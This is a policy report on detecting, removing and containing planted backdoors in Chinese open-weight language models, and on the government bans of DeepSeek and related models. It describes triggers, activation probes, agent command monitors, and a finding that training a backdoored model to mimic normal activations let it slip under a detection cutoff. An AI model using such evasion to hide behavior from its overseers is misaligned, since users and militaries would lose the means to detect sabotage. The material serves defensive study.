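Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes an input. In April 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple classifier could use them to predict when its own *Sleeper Agents* models would misbehave. The researchers gave a model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations in a middle layer each time. They subtracted the second list of activations from the first to get a direction, d. They scored each new prompt as d · h, where h is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, and a high score predicted misbehavior.

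This one pair of answers gave an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning a randomly chosen prompt that would cause misbehavior had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The false alarm rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and one harmless prompt in a thousand sets off a false alarm, the defender will get about a thousand false alarms for every real trigger. On a model with no planted behavior, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

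Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3 percent. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was evidently large enough for many measurements to detect. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it had planted the behaviors.

Later experience supports that caution. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find triggers in altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. One team reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that probes like Anthropic's gave strange but harmless strings about the same scores as real triggers. The team had more success after it began comparing the altered models with the original. If a navy suspects the original DeepSeek model, it has no clean version to compare it with.

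A probe also cannot detect a trigger that is absent from the input, so it is more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test before adoption. The probe scores the prompt before the model writes anything, so the software could withhold the answer and alert a technician.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found a way to get close to an unknown trigger. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. The researchers then run 518 groups of test prompts through both models and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

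Prompts on subjects near the trigger can stand out too. One model misbehaved when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal. Across eight models with planted behaviors, prompts containing the trigger always scored at least about seven standard deviations above normal on one of the study's two measures. The method produces a list of groups for a person to investigate, but it does not prove that a model has a planted behavior. At the study's cutoff, about 26 of the 518 groups would stand out by chance even in a model with no planted behavior.

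The method works less well for a meaningless string, which has no neighboring subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also tried to hide the Harry Potter behavior by training the model to keep its activations close to those of an ordinary model. The behavior then activated less than half the time, down from every time, but in one version that still activated in 48 percent of cases, the Harry Potter prompts fell just below the cutoff. An intelligence service might accept that lower rate in exchange for avoiding detection.

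### Searches of released Chinese models

The same study examined two models as their Chinese developers released them. Prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China scored about five standard deviations above normal in Qwen2.5-7B, while the difference was less than one standard deviation in DeepSeek-7B. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

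In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models' internals without specifying what to look for. They trained a separate network to break down two models' activations into recognizable features, some shared and some specific to one model. They found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They also found American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

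These two studies are the closest published examples of a general search for hidden behaviors in Chinese models, and neither reports a planted trigger. They found political tendencies that a user could also discover by asking questions. The results are somewhat reassuring about crude, topic-based behaviors in small models, but neither study covers the largest Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek models or would be likely to find a narrow trigger such as one contractor's license notice.

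### Removing a behavior without knowing the trigger

If testers know what is wrong, they can train the model on better answers and check the result. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the evidence. The researchers could see the improvement because they knew which question to ask. If testers don't know the trigger, good behavior after retraining could mean that the planted behavior is gone, or only that no test contained the trigger.

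Ordinary fine-tuning weakens planted behaviors without reliably removing them, so researchers have tried more targeted methods. One is latent adversarial training, in which they disturb a model's activations to provoke bad behavior and train the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version of this training removed planted behaviors more effectively in the tested models, without requiring the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using the internal mechanisms that an unknown planted behavior shares with a dummy one.

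Finding where a model detects a trigger may not be enough to disable the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) covers models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. The researchers identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. The researchers found all of these features using prompts that contained the trigger, which a receiving military would not know.

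A military could instead train a trusted model on the foreign model's written answers and discard the foreign weights. Little of a planted behavior should carry over as long as the questions don't contain the trigger, but any political slant still could. This approach also requires another round of training, and the new model would probably be somewhat less capable than the foreign one.

### Limiting the damage

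Containment starts with giving the model work that people or ordinary software can check. If a foreign model writes a program to calculate a convoy's fuel needs, a logistics officer can compare the results with the fuel used on past journeys. If the model estimates an enemy's intentions, there may be no way to check the estimate until the enemy acts. A headquarters could use the model for translation drafts and routine programs but not for threat assessments. The translations would still need spot checks by someone who knows both languages.

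When a model's judgment is hard to check directly, staff can give the same question to a model of different origin. Any behavior Alibaba planted in Qwen should not appear in a model that an American company trained from scratch. However, an American product built on Qwen could share the trigger, and poisoned web pages could affect even separately trained models.

Comparing the foreign model's answers with a trusted model's also produces false alarms. If two sound models disagree on 10 percent of planning questions, staff will review 100 harmless disagreements in every 1,000 answers, and may stop looking closely before a planted error appears. A military with a trusted model good enough to check the foreign one could often use the trusted model instead. But checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so a weaker trusted model may still catch an error such as a route that crosses a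 closed bridge.

All code needs security review, because human programmers and American models also make mistakes. Scanners can detect many ordinary flaws, but a state planting a flaw could run the same scanners first and choose one they miss. Human review of the most sensitive code and limits on what each program can access would still help.

Agents need checks on their actions as well as their answers. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights sorts commands by risk, and a language model then checks whether the riskiest ones fit the user's request. In a test with 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every hidden upload. It wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35 percent for the classifier alone. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test does not measure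 how well the monitor would catch other kinds of harm.

The recommended setup uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B as the judge. A navy that distrusts Chinese models would want a different one, since a judge from the same developer as the agent could share its trigger. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano had a lower false alarm rate, 0.67 percent, but it is a hosted model, so a navy could not use it on a closed network. Even a good monitor of the agent's commands would not detect a skewed assessment that the agent wrote into an ordinary report.

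### What local weights add

Microsoft's scanner cannot examine a closed model that users reach only through its developer's service. A foreign company hosting a model could see the test prompts, recognize who was testing and give clean answers until the tests ended. A military that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can test whether secret unit names trigger a hidden behavior without revealing those names to the developer. It can also run probes while the model is in live use. If the model misbehaves, investigators can replay the saved prompt on the same weights and remove parts of the prompt until the behavior stops, which may isolate the trigger.

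Some checks for poisoned training require more than the downloaded weights. Pallakonda and colleagues found that poisoned training moved one tensor (a block of weights) 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model as clean training did, but they had to train a clean model by the same recipe to make the comparison. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from a training set in which one in eight conversations was poisoned. Five of the seven it rated most worrying were poisoned. This check requires the training data, which are usually private.

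| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Could a navy use it on a Chinese developer's own release? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A measure of the suspected harm | Yes |
| Activation probe | A prompt that contains the trigger | Yes, but only as an alarm in use |
| Activation matching | A trusted model to train | Yes |
| Comparison of weights | A clean model made by the same recipe | No |
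| Check of the training data | The training data | Usually not |

### The limits of certification

Fedasiuk argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors, and the test results support this. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that tests using only a model's responses are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. It adds that full audits of the largest models are expensive and that attackers could design behaviors to evade them. TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began with detection and later put more emphasis on limiting the harm from backdoors. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that both problems still need research.

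Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain specially constructed backdoors, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Those proofs do not show that ordinary training can hide a behavior equally well in today's language models, and several methods have found planted triggers in such models.

A certificate could still usefully record the exact file tested, the kinds of prompts, the number of harmful answers and the scanners used. If three million varied prompts produced no detectable harm, that would be good evidence that such harm occurs in fewer than one in a million similar prompts. The certificate would cover only the tested file, so a fine-tuned or compressed version would need new tests.

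## Which governments have banned which models, and what the bans reach

No test can yet certify that a large model is free of planted behaviors. Governments have instead restricted foreign models by the name of the developer, usually DeepSeek. Most of the bans are meant to prevent a Chinese company from collecting sensitive data through its servers. Some also cover weights on a closed network, but the wording varies so much that a model allowed on one government computer may be banned on another.

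### The bans of early 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and its free chatbot soon topped the app stores. Restrictions followed within days.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | What it restricted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January 24 | Any use of DeepSeek by its people, at work or at home | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks | January 28 | Access to DeepSeek's website | Security concerns, after staff had connected to Chinese servers |
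| Italy's data protection authority | January 30 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it stored it |
| Texas | January 31 | DeepSeek's app on state devices | Harvesting of data for the Chinese Communist Party |
| Taiwan | January 31 | Use by government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border and leaking |
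| Australia | February 4 | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on government systems | An unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | Early February | Access from computers at several ministries, including defense | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York | February 10 | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance, censorship and theft of data |

Private use generally remained legal, though South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app from mid-February until late April. South Korea also limited its use on government computers, as Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) describes. Italy's order had the least to do with national security. The Italian regulator was enforcing privacy law for consumers, and DeepSeek had told it that European rules did not apply to the company.

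Blocking a website or app prevents use of the model hosted there but does not affect local copies. The Pentagon's block, for example, did not affect staff who used DeepSeek's weights through the American platform Ask Sage.

The Navy's and Australia's orders had broader wording. The Navy's cited concerns about the model's origin, which also apply to a copy on a ship with no internet connection, and Australia's covered "products", which could include downloaded weights. But both orders named only DeepSeek. An Australian official who switched to Qwen would not have broken that order, though other rules on AI tools might have applied.

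### What Section 1532 prohibits

Congress went further in the US defense law for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

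The ban defines covered AI narrowly, as AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer holds at least a 20 percent stake. "Successor" AI is included, so DeepSeek cannot escape the ban by releasing a new version under another name.

The definition depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs. A copy of R1 on an isolated server is therefore as illegal as the chatbot on DeepSeek's own servers, and the department's staff could no longer use DeepSeek's weights through a platform like Ask Sage without a waiver.

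The same deadline applied to contractors. Pentagon contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department." A software company with an Air Force contract could still use DeepSeek to build a supermarket's website, but not for its Air Force work.

The law firm Freshfields compares the section with the 2019 ban on Huawei's telecom equipment, but the Pentagon's rules on such equipment are more detailed. Contracting officers follow the revised purchasing rules attached to a Pentagon memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). For nuclear and homeland defense missions, those rules forbid systems in which Huawei or ZTE equipment is a substantial or essential component. Bidders must also declare whether they supply such equipment.

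Section 1532 has no comparable test for components, requires no declaration, and makes no exception for contractors who do not know what is inside their tools. A contractor could break the law by using a coding assistant that quietly sends requests to DeepSeek, even if no one had asked the contractor to check.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
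- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities that support national security
- mission-critical functions

The testing waiver allows the Pentagon to search DeepSeek's models for planted behaviors. The waivers for operations and mission-critical functions are much broader and could cover almost any military use that a Secretary considered important enough. Congress also requires the Secretary to take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk.

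### Whether Alibaba's listing brought in Qwen

Section 1532 also creates a wider category, the "covered artificial intelligence company". A company that produces or provides AI belongs to it if any of these conditions holds:

- It appears on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers Chinese military companies.
- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, in which the Commerce Department combines the government's export and sanctions lists.
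- It is domiciled in a covered nation, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The Secretary determines that such a nation owns, controls or influences it without adequate safeguards.

The law required the Secretary only to consider guidance removing any of these companies' AI that he judged a risk to national security, so it is not an outright ban. If he issues guidance against a particular company's AI, contractors must also stop using it on Pentagon work.

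Summaries of the law often miss this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting systems from covered nations as well as those from DeepSeek and High Flyer. AGORA's summary, printed above the legal text, also blurs the two categories. A contractor that relied on either summary could conclude that the law had banned every Chinese model in January 2026.

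The Pentagon added Alibaba to the Section 1260H list on June 8, 2026. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) reports that the list then had 188 companies. Alibaba had probably been a covered AI company since the law took effect, because its headquarters are in China, so the listing did not by itself make Alibaba's Qwen covered AI. It did settle any dispute that might have arisen because Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. Moonshot AI and MiniMax fall into the same category without being listed if they are domiciled in China.

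Qwen's legal position depends on whether the Secretary has issued guidance against it. Section 1532 does not require him to publish such guidance, so a careful contractor would need to ask the Pentagon office that manages its contract.

The listing also bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from June 30, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). From 2027, the restrictions should extend to listed companies' products bought through other suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

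These purchasing bans are poorly suited to open-weight models, because a contractor can download Qwen without buying anything. Section 805 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, which created them, also exempts components, meaning items supplied as part of something larger. A supplier could argue that a Qwen model inside its product is a component.

Alibaba denies that it has military ties and sued in June. On October 26, a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The ruling concerns lobbyists, not Alibaba's products. A separate law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed Chinese company, and Alibaba had dropped dozens of lobbying firms after the listing. The judge ordered the government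 not to deny contracts because of shared lobbyists.

Alibaba stayed on the list. A temporary order in the same case had already suspended the lobbying rule for Alibaba in July. The Pentagon then told its contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company "for all other purposes". The ruling therefore doesn't change the rules on Qwen.

### The separate rule for intelligence agencies

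Section 6604 of the same defense law gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' national security systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). These systems are used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons and classified information. The standards must also cover systems that contractors operate for the agencies and include exceptions for research and national security purposes.

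The ban in Section 6604 applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That phrase clearly describes the chatbot, but it poorly describes a weights file that an agency loads into vLLM, a free program for running models, because neither the file nor the program is DeepSeek's application. Because Congress used the broader phrase "any artificial intelligence" in Section 1532, a lawyer could argue that Congress meant something narrower in Section 6604.

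The difference could matter at the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department and so does not have to follow Section 1532. It would not matter at the National Security Agency, which is part of the department and must follow that section as well. The Director could remove the difference by defining the application broadly in the standards.

### The Homeland Security order

The order with the broadest wording does not apply to the armed forces. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it on July 24, 2026. According to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026), the government did not file it for public inspection until October 19, and published it the next day.

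The legal basis is a 2018 law that created a council to review risky suppliers. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the Secretary of Homeland Security can act on the council's recommendations for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The Pentagon could therefore use the same law to exclude Qwen from its own systems.

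Under Mullin's order, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes in the most detail, civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from agency systems. Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception for a compelling reason, such as an effect on a critical function. If the days are counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, but Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how to count them.

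Mullin's order excludes civilian agencies' national security systems, which include some of the most sensitive civilian computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, maintains America's nuclear weapons but belongs to the Energy Department, a civilian agency. If it ran a DeepSeek model on a classified weapons-design system, neither the order nor the two sections of the defense law would clearly apply. Its ordinary security rules would probably keep the model out, but those rules do not depend on who made the model.

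#### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Homeland Security does not define the phrase, and it could mean at least three things:

1. products that contain DeepSeek's weights or send requests to its service
2. models that someone else fine-tuned or distilled from a DeepSeek model
3. any software whose programmers used a DeepSeek model to write part of the code

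News outlets describe the order differently. Yonhap says it covers third-party products "using" DeepSeek implementations, which suggests only the first meaning. Bot Mutiny says it covers products "built on" them, which fits the first two. The order's wording, "developed using", could include all three.

The third meaning would be very hard to enforce. An agency would have to ask every software supplier about the tools its programmers had used since early 2025, and many suppliers would not know. Homeland Security probably did not intend this meaning, but a cautious supplier cannot rule it out from the wording.

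The order has a more limited effect on suppliers' own computers. Definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, restrict removal orders to executive agencies' information systems. According to an explanation of the rules on govinfo, the government's publishing site, exclusion and removal orders affect other organizations only to the extent that a particular order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

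#### Homeland Security's reasons

Most of the reasons in the order concern use of DeepSeek's hosted service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user's device. Prompts from government employees could give China intelligence about people and programs. The order also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

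One sentence in the order concerns the models themselves, which "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Malware normally means a harmful program, so the claim fits DeepSeek's app or a tampered download better than the weights. "Other security vulnerabilities" could include a planted behavior but could equally mean the weak resistance to hijacking that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models. Homeland Security gives no example of either in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes.

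The Dispute Index points out that the order bans more than its discussion of hosted services justifies. A civilian agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines must remove them, even though it sends no data to China. The order's only support for that requirement is its sentence about the models.

The advice for the period before removal is also better suited to catching data theft than planted behaviors. Agencies "are encouraged" to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more activity and flag anything unusual. Monitoring traffic could catch a DeepSeek product sending documents to China, but it would not catch a local model that wrote a login page with a missing password check.

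#### China's response

Beijing objected on the day of publication, Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology, and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Mao did not address whether DeepSeek's models contain malware.

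### Trade lists and China's draft export controls

The U.S. Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what others may sell to a foreign company. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai. The listing made it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but it did not stop American contractors from downloading the company's GLM models.

The listing does indirectly make Z.ai a covered AI company under Section 1532, because the Entity List is part of the Consolidated Screening List. News outlets reported in 2025 that the Trump administration was considering similar limits on DeepSeek. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would not change the rules for Pentagon users, because Section 1532 already bans its AI by name.

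China has proposed limits on what its own developers may export. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. Across all fields, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26.

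The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive national data. It also includes AI agents that serve national defense, critical information systems or core government work. For instance, a Chinese company could not sell another country the technology behind an agent it had built for the PLA.

For other models, whether the draft applies depends on how customers access them. It covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts access through websites, apps and APIs (the connections that programs use to send requests to a hosted model). Alibaba could therefore keep serving foreign customers from its own servers without a license, but might need one to install the same model on a customer's machines.

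If Beijing applied the draft export rules to new open-weight releases, it would push foreign users toward hosted services, which are the main concern of the American and Asian bans. The draft would reduce this effect by simplifying licensing for open-source exports. It also exempts technology that is already public, so the versions of Qwen and DeepSeek now on Hugging Face would remain available. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

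The public comment period closed on November 15, though exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. The commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse, and gave the example of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

### Three cases

The American rules apply unevenly when a model runs locally, when its developer is disputed, or when it is no longer in use but its output remains. The table shows how they apply to a contractor working for the Pentagon and to a product on a civilian agency's ordinary system.

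| Case | Does Section 1532 prohibit it? | Does the Homeland Security order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, running on the user's own machines | No, unless the Secretary issues guidance against it | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned | Almost certainly | Yes |
| A Llama model that an American company distilled from R1 | Probably not, but using R1 to make it could be illegal | Probably |
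| Code that a DeepSeek model wrote before the contract began | No | Unclear |
| Code that Qwen wrote before the contract began | No | No |

#### Qwen on a contractor's machines

Suppose an American contractor downloads Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and uses it on its own servers to write maintenance software for the Navy. Alibaba receives neither money nor data. The Pentagon is buying from the contractor, so the ban on direct contracts with Alibaba does not apply. The ban on indirect purchases, due in 2027, would apply only if software written by Qwen counted as Alibaba's product. That ban would more plausibly cover a system delivered with the Qwen weights inside, but the supplier could then rely on the exemption for components.

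The same contractor may not use DeepSeek V4-Pro for this job, even on a computer with no internet connection. But in Booz Allen's tests, which had weaknesses, Qwen3-Coder's code worsened far more than DeepSeek V4-Pro's when it was written for an American agency. By this measure, the law prohibits the model with less evidence against it. An individual contract could forbid both.

#### A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek

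Whether Section 1532 covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B depends on the word "developed", which the section does not define. The ban probably applies, because DeepSeek finished the model and released it under its own name, though a contractor could argue that Meta developed it, since Meta did most of the training. Downloading a copy from an American company's website would not avoid the ban, because that company did not develop the model.

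If an American company puts its own questions to R1 and trains Llama on the answers, it is the developer of the new model. Section 1532 then applies to the company's use of R1 but probably not to the new model. The company would break the law if it used R1 this way to carry out a Pentagon contract, but it might lawfully supply a model it had finished the year before. Some doubt remains because Congress did not specify whether another company's model can be a "successor" to DeepSeek's. This outcome is fairly sensible with regard to planted behaviors, since DeepSeek never had access to the new weights.

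The same wording has a less sensible consequence for Composer 2. If the Secretary issued guidance against AI developed by Moonshot, Anysphere could argue that the guidance did not cover Composer 2 because Anysphere had developed it, even though the product started from Moonshot's Kimi weights. The Homeland Security order would cover a product built from DeepSeek's weights, but it does not mention Moonshot.

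#### Code that a Chinese model has already written

Suppose an engineer used DeepSeek in mid-2025 to write a login page, and her employer sells the software to the Navy in 2026. Section 1532 doesn't apply to her use of DeepSeek, because it covers a contractor's use during a contract and she had stopped before the Navy contract began. The duty to remove covered AI from the department's systems doesn't apply either, because a login page is ordinary code, not AI.

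If she had used DeepSeek while working on the Navy contract after the ban took effect, her employer would have broken the law. Even then, Section 1532 does not require anyone to find, review or remove the code, so any flaw that a planted behavior had put into that page would stay on the Navy's system.

A civilian agency that bought the same software would have to decide how to read "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The broadest reading would require the agency to remove the software even if the code had no flaws. If the engineer had used Qwen, the order would not apply to the software.

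### Which measures mention planted behaviors

None of the bans on DeepSeek explicitly mentions hidden behavior trained into the weights. The stated grounds for the bans and related measures fall into several groups.

| Stated ground | Measures |
|---|---|
| Data collection, leaks or surveillance | Italy, Taiwan, South Korea, Texas, New York, and most of the Homeland Security order |
| Security in general | US Navy, the Pentagon's network block and Australia |
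| Malware or vulnerabilities in the model | One sentence of the Homeland Security order |
| The company's links to China's military | The Section 1260H list |
| None given in the text | The bans on DeepSeek in Sections 1532 and 6604 |
| Misuse of AI and loss of technology | China's draft export controls |

An older procurement rule that names no company or country comes closest to describing a planted behavior. The rule, which the Pentagon's July memo reproduces, defines supply chain risk to include the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. A model trained to write flawed code when a prompt mentions a certain radar would fit that definition, whether it came from Alibaba or from an insider at an American company.

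The rule lets the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military services exclude a risky supplier or product from such systems. To do so, they need a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief and a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. Officials could use this power against Qwen without waiting for guidance under Section 1532.

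However, the rule does not cover routine business systems, and it lists logistics among them. A model that calculates how much fuel a convoy needs might therefore be exempt, even though a wrong answer could strand the convoy.

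## Proposals to ban, test or replace Chinese models

Existing American bans leave most Chinese models legal. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI had just launched Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models and would soon be free to download. The debate that followed was mostly about competition, copying and hacking, so the proposals deal only partly with planted behaviors in military systems.

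### Excluding Chinese models from sensitive work

Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other "untrusted" models by default from government and critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Contractors would have to remove these models from their programmers' computers as well as from finished products. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, went further and told Fox News that the government should not buy software "from companies using Chinese coding tools." Taken literally, that would exclude a supplier that used Qwen only for unrelated commercial work, such as a supermarket's website.

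Booz Allen admits that it cannot prove anyone inserted flaws on purpose, but argues that waiting to act would be expensive. American telephone companies installed equipment from Huawei and ZTE for years, and replacing it is costing billions of dollars. AI-written code would be harder to replace, because few suppliers record which lines a model wrote. This is a good argument for keeping such records for all models, but a weaker one for banning models by country, since Booz Allen's own tests ranked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 best overall.

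Booz Allen also calls a ban symmetrical, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's products are not lawfully available in mainland China. But those products are hosted services, and China's rules did not stop its military researchers from building on Llama's open weights.

Fedasiuk considers a general ban unenforceable. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a rule broad enough to stop this would also catch thousands of derived models whose makers have no link to Chinese intelligence. This objection is weaker for a rule that covers only military suppliers, because the Pentagon can write it into contracts and inspect suppliers' machines. The rule still wouldn't stop a programmer from unknowingly using a product that contains Chinese weights, but it would give the supplier a reason to ask whether a product contains them.

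### Testing first and restricting later

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security commentary from the think tank CNAS, rejects both a quick ban and doing nothing. Its author, who previously led AI diplomacy at the State Department, thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to companies and allies.

Under this plan, CAISI would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results, on a budget of about $60 million a year. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would turn the tests into voluntary standards. Cloud companies would adopt these first, and government buyers would later require them. Defense contractors must now follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information, which became mandatory in the same way. The Commerce Department could then bar American companies from hosting particular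 models, or from offering them for particular uses.

Current testing falls well short of this. The author saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results back for months. According to Microsoft's documentation, models the company does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The administration began its own review of powerful new models in August 2026 but exempted open ones, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

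The plan is least convincing on planted behaviors. The commentary says a standard could measure backdoors, political slant and resistance to hijacking. Testers can measure the last two because they know what to try, but no current test can show that a large model has no backdoor.

The legal precedents it cites do not depend on finding sabotage either. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The department's 2025 rule on connected cars also depends on whether a supplier is subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. By that reasoning, Moonshot's model would be unacceptable for sensitive uses even with a perfect score.

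Others want the same tests for every capable model, whatever its origin. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons and misaligned behavior. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a similar proposal and would deny failing models access to the American market. These tests could catch a model that helps anyone build a weapon, but would probably miss one that miscalculates a convoy's fuel only when a certain brigade's name appears in its input.

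### Security duties for those who distribute models

Fedasiuk would put duties on the companies that host and publish models. The Commerce Department could require sites such as Hugging Face to document where models came from and to scan them for known signs of poisoning. NIST could offer a certificate for weights, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. Fedasiuk would also have Congress extend software liability to distributing models, but leaves open how to divide responsibility between the site and the developer.

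He notes that when Pillar Security told Hugging Face that attackers could hide instructions in a common type of model file, the site declined to treat this as a security problem. His rules would require hosts to look for such tampering. A host could also compare a re-uploaded copy of Qwen with Alibaba's original.

If Alibaba itself planted the behavior, a site hosting the model would have no clean original to compare it with. American courts would struggle to reach a Chinese developer, and it would be harsh to hold a host liable for missing something that no scanner can reliably find. Damages also would not help a brigade that had already acted on a bad plan. Fedasiuk expects sophisticated attackers to move to sites outside American control, and warns that more rules could push developers toward less regulated sites. He mainly aims to deter casual attackers rather than a rival's intelligence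 service.

He also favors labels for products built on Chinese models, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site Rest of World. The CNAS commentary objects that a label means little without public test results. Even without those results, though, a label would have shown a defense supplier that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

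### Open use with Western alternatives

Lukasz Olejnik, who criticized Booz Allen's methods, uses both American and Chinese open models daily. He told Fox News that banning them would hold back innovation and national security, and that American and European companies should release their own strong open-weight models. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed concerns about Kimi K3, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used."

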